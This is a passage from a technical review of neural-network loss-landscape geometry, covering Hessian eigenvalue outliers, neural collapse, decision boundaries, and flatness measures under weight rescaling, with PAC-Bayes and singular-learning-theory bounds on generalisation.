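With ten classes, the class part contributes 10 eigenvalues and the cross-class part 80. A small remainder comes from the average gradients for the correct labels, which are close to zero at the end of training. Papyan tested the split on a VGG11 trained on 136 images per class from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On a logarithmic scale, the spectrum of the Gauss-Newton matrix had three separate groups of eigenvalues. Subtracting the class part removed the outliers, subtracting the within-class part removed the main bulk, and subtracting the cross-class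 part removed a small group below the main bulk. This small group moved away from the main bulk during training and merged with it as the number of examples grew, which helps explain why earlier measurements had missed it.

Subtraction shows which gradients an eigenvalue comes from, but not why the class averages are so large. Fort and Ganguli's clusters partly explain their size. When the network is confident that an example belongs to class c, ḡ is close to g_c, so the hypothetical gradient for label j is close to g_c − gⱼ. If the gradients of each logit were identical on all inputs, these differences would span only nine directions. The cross-class group can therefore arise only if the gradients also depend on the class of the input.

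### Neural collapse

*Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning* (Garrod and Keating, 2026) derives that dependence from neural collapse. In neural collapse, the activations of all the examples in a class converge to a single vector, the class mean, and the class means spread as far apart as they can. This is common in classifiers trained well beyond the point where they fit their data. In deep neural collapse, this also happens in several layers before the last.

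Garrod and Keating studied a simplified network in which the activations entering the last few layers are free variables, with the squared loss and a penalty on large weights. They proved that at the best solution, with K classes, the Hessian of one intermediate layer's weights has exactly K² non-zero eigenvalues. Each corresponding eigenvector belongs to an ordered pair of classes, including each class paired with itself. Moving the weights along it adds the second class's mean to the next-layer activations of examples from the first class, so that "cat" examples might start to look more like "dog" examples. Any other change to the layer's weights has no effect on the training outputs to first order.

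In this model all K² eigenvalues are equal. The separate cross-class group appears only when cross-entropy replaces the squared loss. As a check, Garrod and Keating trained a standard image network, followed by several fully connected layers, on handwritten digits. In one of these layers, 100 outliers emerged from the bulk early in training, and the predicted eigenvectors soon aligned with the actual ones.

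The extension to the whole network requires the number of collapsed layers to grow without limit. With ReLU layers, complete collapse isn't always the best solution, so it has to be assumed. The theory also describes a different state from the one Fort and Ganguli measured. Under complete collapse, the class means in these layers are orthogonal, so the gradients of one logit on two different classes are orthogonal too. Fort and Ganguli found that such gradients point in similar directions, so their networks can't have been fully collapsed. Yet a model built on those gradients matched the outliers that other researchers had measured, so collapse is probably not the only way outliers arise.

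### The decision boundary

In all these accounts, the number of outliers depends on the number of classes. Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* that the outliers instead reflect the decision boundary, the set of inputs for which the network gives its two most probable classes equal probability.

Their simplest example is a ReLU network with two layers of weights, trained on five points on a line in two classes. The trained network changed its prediction at two places on the line, and the Hessian had two outlier eigenvalues. The eigenvector of the larger outlier lined up with the gradients of inputs near the right-hand boundary point, and the other eigenvector lined up with the gradients of inputs near the left-hand one. Fort and Ganguli's model would give a single outlier for two classes.

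To study larger cases, they needed a gradient for every possible input, including unlabeled ones, so they used the "reinforcing gradient", which is the gradient of the loss when the network's own prediction serves as the label. They computed it across a two-dimensional input space and measured its cosine with each of the top five eigenvectors of the Hessian. For three classes drawn from Gaussian clusters, the cosine with the leading eigenvectors was close to 1 or −1 along the decision boundary and changed sign from one side to the other. The gradient aligned, up to sign, with the top eigenvector along the boundary between one pair of classes and with the next eigenvector along the boundary between another pair.

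The change of sign at the decision boundary follows from the definition of the reinforcing gradient. Take two classes, A and B, and let g be the gradient of A's logit minus B's and p the probability of A. The reinforcing gradient is −(1 − p)g where the network predicts A, and pg where it predicts B. At the boundary p is ½, so the gradient jumps from −½g to ½g, and its cosine with any vector not orthogonal to g must change sign. The cosine's absolute value, which is close to 1 at the boundary, is more informative.

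This may be because the factor p(1 − p) in the cross-entropy formula gives the most weight to the training examples the network is least sure about, which usually lie close to the boundary. If two parts of the boundary depend on different hidden units, the gradients there involve different weights, and each part can have its own outlier. Sabanayagam and colleagues also observed that the top eigenvector follows the part of the boundary with the smallest margin, the part closest to the training data, which fits this explanation.

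They then looked at what happens when the boundary gets more complicated. In addition to normal training, they used an adversarial initialisation, in which the network first learns random labels and then trains on the real ones from there. They also tried starting with very large weights. On the Gaussian clusters, normal training led to two outliers and a simple boundary. The adversarial start led to a much more complex boundary and more outliers, and the large weights to a slightly more complex boundary. Sabanayagam and colleagues summarised each network by the share of all eigenvectors that had a noticeable average alignment with the training gradients. Averages over five runs were:

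| Start of training | Share of aligned eigenvectors | Hessian trace | Sharpness | Length of the weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.055 | 0.176 | 0.114 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial | 0.156 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 105.0 |
| Large weights | 0.114 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 98.2 |

The share of aligned eigenvectors ranks the networks correctly by generalisation, while the trace and the sharpness rank them in reverse. The adversarial start gave the worst generalisation and the flattest minimum. Sabanayagam and colleagues note that the networks that generalised badly needed the most training. Longer training on cross-entropy tends to make a network more confident, which shrinks p(1 − p) and therefore the curvature. On the digits 0, 1 and 7, the adversarial start again gave a larger share of aligned eigenvectors and a smaller trace.

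The stronger claim, that the number of outliers is proportional to the boundary's complexity, isn't well supported. Sabanayagam and colleagues measure complexity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary. On a two-class checkerboard dataset, they produced one network with an almost straight boundary and a narrow margin, and another with a more crooked boundary and a wide margin. Both had two outliers and nearly the same share of aligned eigenvectors, although the second network generalised better. The researchers had to estimate the margin separately to tell the networks apart. They searched for an artificial input whose gradient aligned as closely as possible with the top eigenvector, and measured its distance to the training examples with the most extreme alignment. They also warn that the eigenvectors that follow the boundary don't match the outliers one to one, and that the measure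 can miss a complicated boundary far from any training example.

The networks had only about 100,000 weights, few enough to compute the Hessian exactly, and the datasets were also small. The real boundary for the digits couldn't be seen directly, so the evidence there comes from colouring a two-dimensional projection of the images by alignment. The algebra supports the link between top eigenvectors and uncertain examples well, but it is much less certain that the number of outliers measures the complexity of the boundary in a large network.

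### Which boundaries a network can learn

With two classes, the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two logits are equal, and the input gradient of their difference is perpendicular to it. In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) average the outer product of the input gradient with itself over many random initialisations and inputs. The resulting matrix G is large in the directions in which the architecture's output tends to vary.

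For a fully connected ReLU network before training, G is proportional to the identity matrix, so no direction is favoured. Architectures with pooling favour some directions. If a network averages all the pixels of an image and multiplies the result by a weight, its input gradient has the same value at every pixel. G is then non-zero in only one direction, and training cannot make the network respond to the difference between two pixels. Real convolutional networks are less extreme, but some of their directions are still far stronger than others.

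Movahedi and colleagues proved that in a linear convolutional network with one hidden layer and pooling, G at first changes in proportion to GSG, where S is the covariance of the training inputs. If S is the identity and G has entries 1 and 0.01 for two directions, the entries of GSG are 1 and 0.0001, so G changes 10,000 times more slowly in the second direction. From this they conjecture that in general the geometry stays almost unchanged throughout training in the directions where G starts out small, which they call the geometric invariance hypothesis.

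One of their tests uses two classes arranged as concentric circles in a plane, with noise in all the other input dimensions. A wide enough fully connected network can learn the circular boundary in any plane. ResNet18, a standard and much larger convolutional network, learned it when both axes of the plane were strong directions of G, but failed to generalise when one axis was a weak direction. Its training loss still fell in the weak case, because it used the noise in other directions to fit the examples.

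They also relabelled real photographs according to a single chosen direction in pixel space. Every network reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was lower for directions lower in the GSG ranking. This result is harder to interpret, since a direction can rank low simply because photographs hardly vary along it. The circles are better evidence, because the researchers placed the useful signal themselves. The theorems cover only the start of training in simple networks with the squared loss, and the networks in the photograph experiments had no normalisation layers. The hypothesis therefore remains a conjecture for the networks people use in practice.

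Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?*, studied how a network's internal features stretch or shrink small regions of the input space. Very wide random networks do this in a highly symmetric way, but trained classifiers magnify the regions along their decision boundaries, so a small change to an input moves the features further there than elsewhere. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundaries of image classifiers directly in the full input space. The training method affected the boundary's curvature and its distance from the data much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. This doesn't contradict the results of Movahedi and colleagues, which are only about the direction a boundary can face.

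### Depth and the coupling between layers

The architecture also affects the Hessian's eigenvalues directly. For example, a network might multiply its input by L weights in turn. If the weights, input and target all equal 1, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is a vector of L ones. Its squared length is L, so the sharpness is also L. The two-weight network at (1, 1) is the case L = 2. The network computes the same function for every L, but the curvature grows with depth.

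Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, extend this to linear networks with many inputs and outputs. They made the data as balanced as possible, with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a target that uses r input and r output directions, all equally strongly. They proved that the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues still form two clusters, with r² eigenvalues in the upper one. With a uniform initialisation, the eigenvalues in the upper cluster are exactly L times as large as those in the lower.

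This happens because more layers can produce some changes in the network's function than others. When a change sends a certain input direction to a certain output direction, all L layers can contribute if the network already uses both directions. If it uses only the output direction, only the first layer can contribute, because no later layer receives that input. If it uses only the input direction, only the last layer can. A simulation with 10 inputs, 16 outputs, r = 4 and three layers gave 16 eigenvalues in the upper cluster and 72 in the lower, with the upper ones about 3 times as large. With the tanh activation function after each layer, this ratio still followed L at depths from 2 to 7.

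The title of Deng and colleagues' paper claims more than their theorem proves. They show that a split doesn't require unbalanced data, but the number of eigenvalues in the upper cluster, r², still depends on the target. If the network has r inputs and r outputs and uses all of them, the lower cluster is empty and there is no split. So the data determine how many large eigenvalues there are, and depth widens the gap below them. Deng and colleagues call the lower cluster the bulk, although it lies above zero and the great majority of eigenvalues in their simulations are at zero.

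The chain of weights also shows the danger of treating layers separately. Its Hessian is an L × L matrix filled with ones. Many practical methods keep only the diagonal blocks, one per layer. Here that leaves the identity matrix, whose largest eigenvalue is 1 instead of L, and all the flat directions disappear.

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, tested this approximation in language models. They multiplied the full Hessian by a random vector and took the part of the result belonging to one layer. Then they set the vector to zero outside that layer and multiplied again. If the layers were independent, the two results would be the same. In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights and 28 layers, the average difference was 94% of the size of the full result, and the average cosine between the two results was 0.31.

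A random vector is spread over all 28 layers, so 27 of them contribute to the difference, and each link between layers can be weaker than the curvature within a layer. If these contributions are independent and similar in size, a cosine of 0.31 means that the typical link is about 60% as strong as the curvature within a layer, which is still far too much to ignore.

A second test, on a DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion weights that Granziol and Juarev had fine-tuned, gave an average cosine of 0.004 and a difference of 121%. This is harder to explain, because the full result includes the single-layer result. The two should therefore be at least somewhat aligned unless the other layers systematically cancel the single-layer part. Numerical noise in the two measurements would also produce a cosine near zero, so the Qwen result is more convincing.

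### Spectra of large language models

Numerical noise is a serious problem at this scale. Granziol and Juarev use the formula with two gradients because it works when a model's weights are spread over many processors. If the step ε is too small, the two gradients are almost equal and rounding errors dominate their difference. If it is too large, the curvature changes along the step. In Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, clear outliers appeared for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. With ε at 0.00001 or 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, so a researcher who tried only one of those values could easily conclude that the model had no outliers.

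With a suitable step, the spectrum was quite stable. In Pythia-160M, it didn't change meaningfully with 30 times as much data, and in a version with 1.4 billion weights it was fairly consistent across the same range of steps. So a small sample of the training data may be enough to estimate the spectrum's overall shape.

The largest model Granziol and Juarev measured was OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights. Its Hessian spectrum on a set of Wikipedia articles had very large negative eigenvalues, so the model was not at a minimum of the loss on this text. They call the plot "only indicative" because they don't know what data the model was trained on. The plot also comes from ten Lanczos steps, which give at most ten positions for 120 billion eigenvalues. A language model's classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, so ten positions are too few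 to show whether the number of outliers still follows the number of classes.

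## Measures of flatness, rescaling of weights and generalisation bounds

Sharpness and the Hessian trace describe the loss as a function of the weights, but how well a network generalises depends only on the function it computes.

### The rescaling objection

In the network f(x) = a·b·x, multiplying a by a positive number α and dividing b by it leaves every output unchanged. At a minimum with ab = 1, the Hessian changes to

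[ b²/α²  1 ; 1  α²a² ]

Going from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises the Hessian trace from 2 to 100.01. With α = 1,000, the trace is about a million.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that the sharpness of a minimum in a ReLU network depends on how the weights are scaled. Since ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for positive α, multiplying the weights into a layer by α and dividing the weights out of it by α leaves the outputs unchanged. Every minimum with a non-zero Hessian therefore has an equivalent that is arbitrarily sharp. In deep networks, rescaling can often enlarge many of the Hessian's eigenvalues at once, so a measure that tolerates a few sharp directions doesn't solve the problem.

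Measures that don't use the Hessian have similar problems. Keskar and colleagues measure sharpness by the highest loss in a small region around the minimum. At (100, 0.01), a step of only 0.01 reaches b = 0, where the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is ½, so this minimum counts as sharp. If flatness is instead measured by the volume of the connected low-loss region, every minimum in the two-weight network counts as infinitely flat, because the region is a strip along the hyperbola whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/a, and the area under 1/a is infinite.

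Changing the coordinates of the weights can change the curvature at a minimum, just as rescaling can. Suppose the loss is ½(w − 1)², with curvature 1 at its minimum. If the software stores u instead, with w = u³, the curvature at the same minimum is 9. Dinh and colleagues point out that input gradients also depend on coordinates. They are 255 times larger for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 than for the same pixels stored as 0 to 255.

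So raw curvature depends on which weights represent the function, and a sharp minimum can still generalise well. It could still be true that, among the minima training reaches in a fixed parametrisation, the flatter ones generalise better. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 can't settle where the sharpness exceeds 20, so it would never stay at (10, 0.1). Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, adds that rescaling also changes the size and direction of the gradient, and this isn't taken as a reason to stop using gradient descent.

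The objection is also one-sided, because rescaling can make any good minimum look sharp but may not be able to make every bad one look flat. Starting from (1, 1), the trace is α² + 1/α², which has no upper limit but never falls below 2. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) likewise shows that rescaling can raise the sharpness of deep linear networks without limit, and derives lower bounds on the sharpness of their minima.

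### Measures that allow for rescaling

One reply is to measure changes to the weights in proportion to their size. Kwon and colleagues did this with adaptive sharpness, which they introduced in *ASAM* (2021). In the weight-by-weight form that appears in *SAMSON* (2022), it is

max L(w + ε) − L(w), over all ε with ‖ε/|w|‖ ≤ ρ

The division is separate for each weight, so a weight of 10 may move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. In the two-weight network, changing a by a fraction u and b by a fraction v multiplies ab by (1 + u)(1 + v). The loss then rises by about ½(u + v)², so the worst-case rise is about ρ² at every minimum, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Relative flatness, which multiplies a layer's curvature by the size of its weights, uses the same idea. Adaptive sharpness still depends on the coordinates. In the example with w = u³, a 1% change in u is roughly a 3% change in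 w, so the curvature for proportional changes is again nine times larger in u than in w.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, remove this dependence by measuring distance through the change in the network's predicted probabilities. Their measure is

(1/n) Σ ∇ℓᵢᵀ F⁺ ∇ℓᵢ

where ∇ℓᵢ is the per-example gradient and F⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher matrix, which inverts it only in the directions where it isn't zero. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates changes the gradients and the Fisher matrix in ways that cancel exactly.

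This invariance has a price. Take a classifier with two classes, write pᵢ for the probability it gives to the correct class, and suppose that the output gradients of the training examples are linearly independent. This is possible only if there are at least as many weights as examples. Using the two-class formulas for the gradient and the Fisher matrix, the whole measure reduces to

Σ (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ

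The output gradients no longer appear in the exact measure, so for such a network it depends only on how well the network fits its training labels, not on the shape of the loss landscape.

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, keep the shape of the spectrum and discard its size. They divide the eigenvalues λᵢ of one layer's Hessian by their sum, treat the results as probabilities, and take minus their Rényi entropy:

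−1/(1 − q) · log Σ (λᵢ / tr H)^q

The order q is positive and not equal to 1, and a higher order puts more weight on the largest eigenvalues. The measure is low when the eigenvalues are all similar and high when a few dominate. If two inputs at interpolation have output gradients of equal length, and the cosine of the angle between those gradients is c, the measure for q = 2 is log((1 + c²)/2), which depends only on how nearly parallel the gradients are.

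Multiplying a layer's weights by α divides every eigenvalue of that layer's Hessian by α², and dividing by the trace removes this factor. Dividing by the trace doesn't remove the effect of rescaling from the whole network's Hessian, because each layer changes by a different factor. It also fails within a single layer when the units are rescaled by different amounts. For example, if two units contribute eigenvalues of 1 each, multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 changes the eigenvalues to 0.01 and 1, which makes the spectrum very uneven.

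Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, instead count how many directions the data determine. Their soft rank is

tr(H(H + γI)⁻¹) = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ)

where γ is the weight-decay coefficient, the strength of a penalty ½γ‖w‖² on large weights. An eigenvalue much larger than γ counts as almost 1, and one much smaller counts as almost 0. With γ = 0.01, the soft rank is 0.995 at (1, 1) and 0.9999 at (10, 0.1), although the traces differ by a factor of fifty.

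They answer the rescaling objection by noting that rescaling changes the weight decay penalty, which is 0.01 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (10, 0.1). The second point is therefore not a minimum of the loss that training with weight decay minimises. As γ goes to zero, the soft rank approaches the ordinary rank of the Hessian, which rescaling cannot change.

| Measure | Unchanged by rescaling whole layers | Unchanged by rescaling single units | Unchanged by any smooth change of coordinates |
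|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace, sharpness | No | No | No |
| Adaptive sharpness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Information-geometric sharpness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rényi sharpness of one layer | Yes | No | No |
| Soft rank with fixed γ | Only approximately, if the non-zero eigenvalues stay far above γ | Same | Same |
| Rank of the Hessian at a minimum | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Shoham and colleagues prove that for a calibrated model with weak weight decay and many training examples, the expected generalisation gap is about the soft rank divided by the number of examples. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. The proof also assumes that the model's errors and confidence are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. A soft rank of 500 with 10,000 training examples would mean a gap of about 0.05.

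In tests on small image classifiers, the soft rank ordered the networks by generalisation gap much more accurately than the trace did, with a rank correlation of 0.84 against 0.28. Part of this advantage may come from the weight decay γ, which the experiments varied and which appears in the soft rank but not in the trace.

### Why confident networks look flat

Rescaling the weights shows that minima that generalise well can be sharp. With cross-entropy, flat minima can also generalise badly, and this does not depend on two settings of the weights computing the same function.

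With two classes, an example contributes p(1 − p)ggᵀ to the Gauss-Newton matrix. Use the two-weight network as a classifier, with ab as the difference between the correct and the wrong logit on the input x = 1. Enlarging both weights together then has this effect:

| Weights (a, b) | Probability of the correct class, p | p(1 − p) | Squared length of the output gradient | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
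| (1, 1) | 0.73 | 0.197 | 2 | 0.39 |
| (2, 2) | 0.98 | 0.0177 | 8 | 0.14 |
| (3, 3) | 0.9999 | 0.00012 | 18 | 0.0022 |

All three networks assign every input to the same class, but the last looks almost 200 times flatter than the first because, as the weights grow, the squared gradient grows only as a power of their size, while p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially. Granziol makes this argument for feed-forward networks in general. Measuring changes in proportion to the weights doesn't prevent this apparent flattening. The trace for proportional changes rises from 0.39 in the first network to 0.57 in the second, then falls to 0.02 in the third.

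Weight decay should therefore make minima sharper, even though it usually improves generalisation. Granziol first tested this with logistic regression on handwritten digits, where the loss is convex and so has no separate minima. As the weight-decay coefficient rose from 0 to 0.0001 and 0.0005, validation accuracy rose from 93.48% to 94% and 94.08%, and sharpness from 12.3 to 14.2 and 15.8. The penalty directly adds only its coefficient to each Hessian eigenvalue, which is too little to explain the rise in sharpness. In a deep image classifier, weight decay raised validation accuracy from 73.12% to 77.36%, and the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues became 60 times larger.

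These results make it unsafe to compare raw curvature between networks with different levels of confidence. They don't settle whether curvature is informative among networks with the same training loss and similar weights.

The problem is just as serious in theory. If a ReLU network classifies all its training examples correctly, multiplying its output weights by a growing factor drives both the training loss and the curvature to zero, however badly the network does on new examples. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025), by Qiao and Wang, proves that even for networks with a single input, arbitrarily flat interpolating solutions exist and flatness alone does not ensure generalisation.

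For models that aren't calibrated, Shoham and colleagues multiply the soft rank by a correction factor, the ratio of the squared error to the model's uncertainty. With two classes and one example, this ratio is (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. For a training example with p = 0.99, the ratio is about 0.01. If the network is equally confident about a new example but wrong, p is 0.01 and the ratio is 99. We therefore can't estimate the factor from the training data once a network has overfitted, which is when the correction matters most.

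### Flatness in a PAC-Bayes bound

The best-known theoretical argument for flat minima uses PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to randomly perturbed networks. Choose a probability distribution P over the weights before seeing the data, called the prior, and a distribution Q afterwards. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n independent training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

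average test loss under Q ≤ average training loss under Q + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ]

Here "test loss" means the expected loss on new data. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q has moved from P.

Now let Q be the trained weights w plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² on every weight, and let P be the same noise around a fixed point w₀, for instance the initial weights. At a minimum, the noise raises the average training loss by about ½σ² tr H. The divergence between the two Gaussians is ‖w − w₀‖²/2σ². The bound becomes

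average test loss ≤ L(w) + ½σ² tr H + √[ (‖w − w₀‖²/2σ² + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ]

More noise raises the middle term and lowers the last one. A flat minimum tolerates more noise, so it can have a smaller total. If we ignore the logarithm and the small cost of choosing σ after training, the best σ makes the last two terms add up to

1.5 × (tr H · ‖w − w₀‖² / 4n)^(1/3)

With 50,000 examples and a squared distance of 100, this is about 0.26 for a trace of 10. For a trace of 1,000 it is 1.19, which is useless because the loss is never above 1.

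This guarantee covers the noisy network, so applying it to w itself requires assuming that adding noise doesn't lower the average test loss. It is also only an upper limit, so the network with a trace of 1,000 may generalise well even though the bound can't show it. Finally, the approximation ½σ² tr H is accurate only when the noise is small, but the last term shrinks as the noise grows.

The rescaling objection also applies to the bound, which depends on the product of the trace and the squared distance from w₀. In the two-weight network with w₀ = 0, both equal a² + b², so rescaling the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises the product from 4 to about 10,000.

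Shaping the noise can reduce the dependence on the trace. In one of their bounds, Zhang and colleagues spread the noise over an ellipsoid that is long in flat directions and short in steep ones. The average rise in the loss then doesn't depend on the eigenvalues, which affect the bound only through the Rényi entropy in the complexity term. But their theory treats the difference between the training sample and the full distribution as a random perturbation of the training inputs, which works only if the classes are well separated.

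### Where the flattest solutions provably generalise

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, study a setting where they can follow the effect of rescaling exactly. The target is a multi-index model, which depends on only a few directions in a d-dimensional input. The inputs are Gaussian, there are as many training examples as input dimensions, and the loss is squared error. The network has two layers of weights and at least as many hidden units as training examples, so it can interpolate the data. Its activation function is homogeneous, like ReLU or the square.

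Vardhan and colleagues first remove the effect of rescaling by finding the lowest trace that each interpolating network can reach when its units are rescaled. With ReLU and incoming weight vectors of length 1, this minimum is about √d times the sum of the absolute output weights. (All their results hold up to constants and logarithmic factors.) The minimum is high for some bad networks. If the hidden units are nearly perpendicular to the few directions that matter, the labels are almost random relative to the units' outputs, so the network can interpolate only with large output weights. They prove that, however such a network is rescaled, its trace is at least √n times the lower limit for all interpolating networks with ReLU, and at least n^(2/3) times with the square activation. With 10,000 examples, these factors are 100 and about 460.

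The second result concerns targets that are sums of functions that each depend on one direction of the input. Suppose the network can represent the target almost exactly and the labels have very little noise. Then an interpolating network whose trace is within a constant factor of the lowest possible has a test loss that approaches the best achievable as n grows. The low trace keeps every output weight small, which is enough for this result without assuming that the hidden units have found the right directions.

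The conditions are strict. When the number of hidden units is proportional to n, the standard deviation of the label noise has to shrink faster than 1/n. The probabilities in the theorems also apply to one network at a time, not to all the flattest networks at once, which matters because training uses the data to select the network.

The theory also limits any bound that guarantees good generalisation for every minimum whose trace is below a threshold. With ReLU, rescaling can give the bad networks a trace of about √(dn), so such a bound is vacuous once its threshold is that high. With 10,000 examples and 10,000 dimensions, the lower limit on the trace is about 100 and the bad networks appear at about 10,000. For flatness to guarantee good generalisation, the trace therefore has to be close to its lower limit.

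In simulations with 100 input dimensions, 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units, lower traces accompanied lower test losses for targets made of five directions. This relationship was weak with a single direction and ReLU, and it did not hold for a target that depended on half of the input dimensions, a case the theory doesn't cover.

With other data, even the flattest networks can fail to generalise. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found three cases among ReLU networks with two layers of weights. In the first, flatness provably implies generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest networks don't generalise, and neither do those found by algorithms that minimise sharpness. In the third, some of the flattest networks again don't generalise, but the algorithms find ones that do, so something other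 than low sharpness must explain their success. Vardhan and colleagues note that the counterexample in this work uses inputs whose entries are all 1 or −1, and argue that it doesn't arise with Gaussian inputs.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which distinguishes w⁴ from w⁶ by how fast the low-loss region shrinks, expresses this rate as a single number. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near a minimum whose loss is less than ε above it. As ε goes to zero,

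V(ε) ≈ C · ε^μ

up to logarithmic factors, and the exponent μ is the local learning coefficient. It is ½ for w², ¼ for w⁴ and 1/6 for w⁶. A lower coefficient means that the region shrinks more slowly, so the minimum is more degenerate. With d weights and positive curvature in every direction, μ is d/2.

In the two-weight network, the low-loss strip near any point of the hyperbola has a width proportional to √ε, so μ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Rescaling changes the constant C but not the exponent μ, and the same is true of any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. The strip's infinite length doesn't affect μ either, because the definition uses only a small neighbourhood.

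When the minima form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically away from it, μ is half the rank of the Hessian. At more degenerate points, μ and half the rank differ. If the target for x = 1 is 0 instead of 1, the loss is ½(ab)² and the minima are the two axes, which cross at the origin. The Hessian is zero there, so half its rank is 0, but μ is still ½.

The coefficient μ matters in Bayesian statistics, where the logarithm of the posterior probability near a minimum is about −nL − μ ln n. With 10,000 examples, raising μ by 1 lowers this logarithm as much as raising the summed training loss by 9.2. This explains why a Bayesian posterior would favour degenerate minima, but SGD doesn't sample from the posterior, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to it. With cross-entropy loss and perfectly separable data, the loss has no minimum at finite weights, so μ is strictly undefined.

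To estimate μ, researchers sample weights near the trained network, with a penalty that keeps the samples close, and measure the average rise in loss. The result differs slightly from the quantity in the definition. In the limit, a direction with curvature 10⁻⁹ contributes ½, just like one with curvature 100, but in a finite sample the flatter direction hardly raises the loss. If the walls are quadratic, the estimate is exactly half the soft rank of the Hessian, with a threshold that depends on the strength of the penalty and the number of examples.

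## Why flat minima limit sensitivity to the input

Flatness in the weights can matter when a trained network is given new data, even though only the input changes. One reason is that the first layer multiplies the weights by the input, so a small change to either can have the same effect on the rest of the network.

### The same signal in both gradients

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, turned this observation into an inequality. Write the network as f(x) = h(W₁x), where W₁ is the matrix of first-layer weights and h is the rest of the network. Let s be the gradient of h with respect to W₁x. This is the signal that arrives at the first layer when software computes gradients backwards from the output. By the chain rule,

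gradient with respect to W₁ = s xᵀ

input gradient = W₁ᵀ s

The first has length ‖s‖·‖x‖. The second has length at most ‖W₁‖·‖s‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Eliminating ‖s‖ gives

‖input gradient‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖gradient with respect to W₁‖

The gradient with respect to W₁ is only one part of the full output gradient, so it can't be longer than the whole. For the squared loss at interpolation, the mean squared length of the output gradients is the Hessian trace. Squaring both sides and averaging over the training examples therefore gives

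mean of ‖input gradient‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / min ‖xᵢ‖²) · tr H

If the Hessian trace is small, the network can't be very sensitive to its training inputs, unless the first-layer weights are large or some input is close to zero.

Ma and Ying list convolutional networks among those with the required structure, but the derivation needs every entry of W₁ to be a separate weight. A convolutional layer reuses the same weights at many positions, and the contributions from different positions can cancel. For example, take f(x) = v₁wx₁ + v₂wx₂, with a shared weight w = 1, v = (1, −1), the input (1, 1) and the target 0. The network fits this example, and its Hessian trace is 2. With ‖W₁‖² = 1 and ‖x‖² = 2, the inequality would limit the squared input gradient to 1, but it is 2. For convolutional networks, the evidence for a link between the two gradients therefore comes more from measurements than from this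 proof.

Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and VGG11 on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate with the batch size fixed at 20, and the batch size with the learning rate fixed at 0.1. For each trained network, they compared the root-mean-square length of the output gradients with that of the input gradients. The two were strongly correlated in both architectures, though Ma and Ying give no correlation coefficients. High learning rates and small batches tended to produce low values of both, as their theory of SGD's stability predicts.

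### How the first layer can swamp the curvature

The network with two weights, f(x) = a·(b·x), shows how much the factor ‖W₁‖ matters. Its first layer is b. At x = 1, taking the square root of both sides of the inequality gives an upper bound of b√(a² + b²) on the input gradient. The true input gradient is ab, which is 1 at every minimum.

| Weights (a, b) | Hessian trace | Bound on the input gradient | True input gradient |
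|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 1.00 | 1 |
| (0.1, 10) | 100.01 | 100 | 1 |

The last two minima have the same trace, but the bound is almost exact at one and a hundred times too high at the other. Since ab = 1, the bound simplifies to √(1 + b⁴). As b falls from 1 towards zero, the bound gets tighter while the trace grows without limit, so sharper minima in this range have better guarantees.

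Ma and Ying reply that SGD doesn't find such unbalanced solutions in practice. In a ReLU network, training with very small steps preserves certain differences between the sizes of neighbouring layers. In the two-weight network, the preserved quantity is a² − b², so training from equal positive weights ends at (1, 1), where the bound is only 41% too high. They also found that the average norm of W₁ in the FashionMNIST network rose from 1.03 at the start of training to 2.01 after 10,000 updates and 2.27 after 50,000, by which time it had nearly stopped growing. This suggests that the norm doesn't grow without limit, but the inequality contains its square, which grew almost fivefold during this run.

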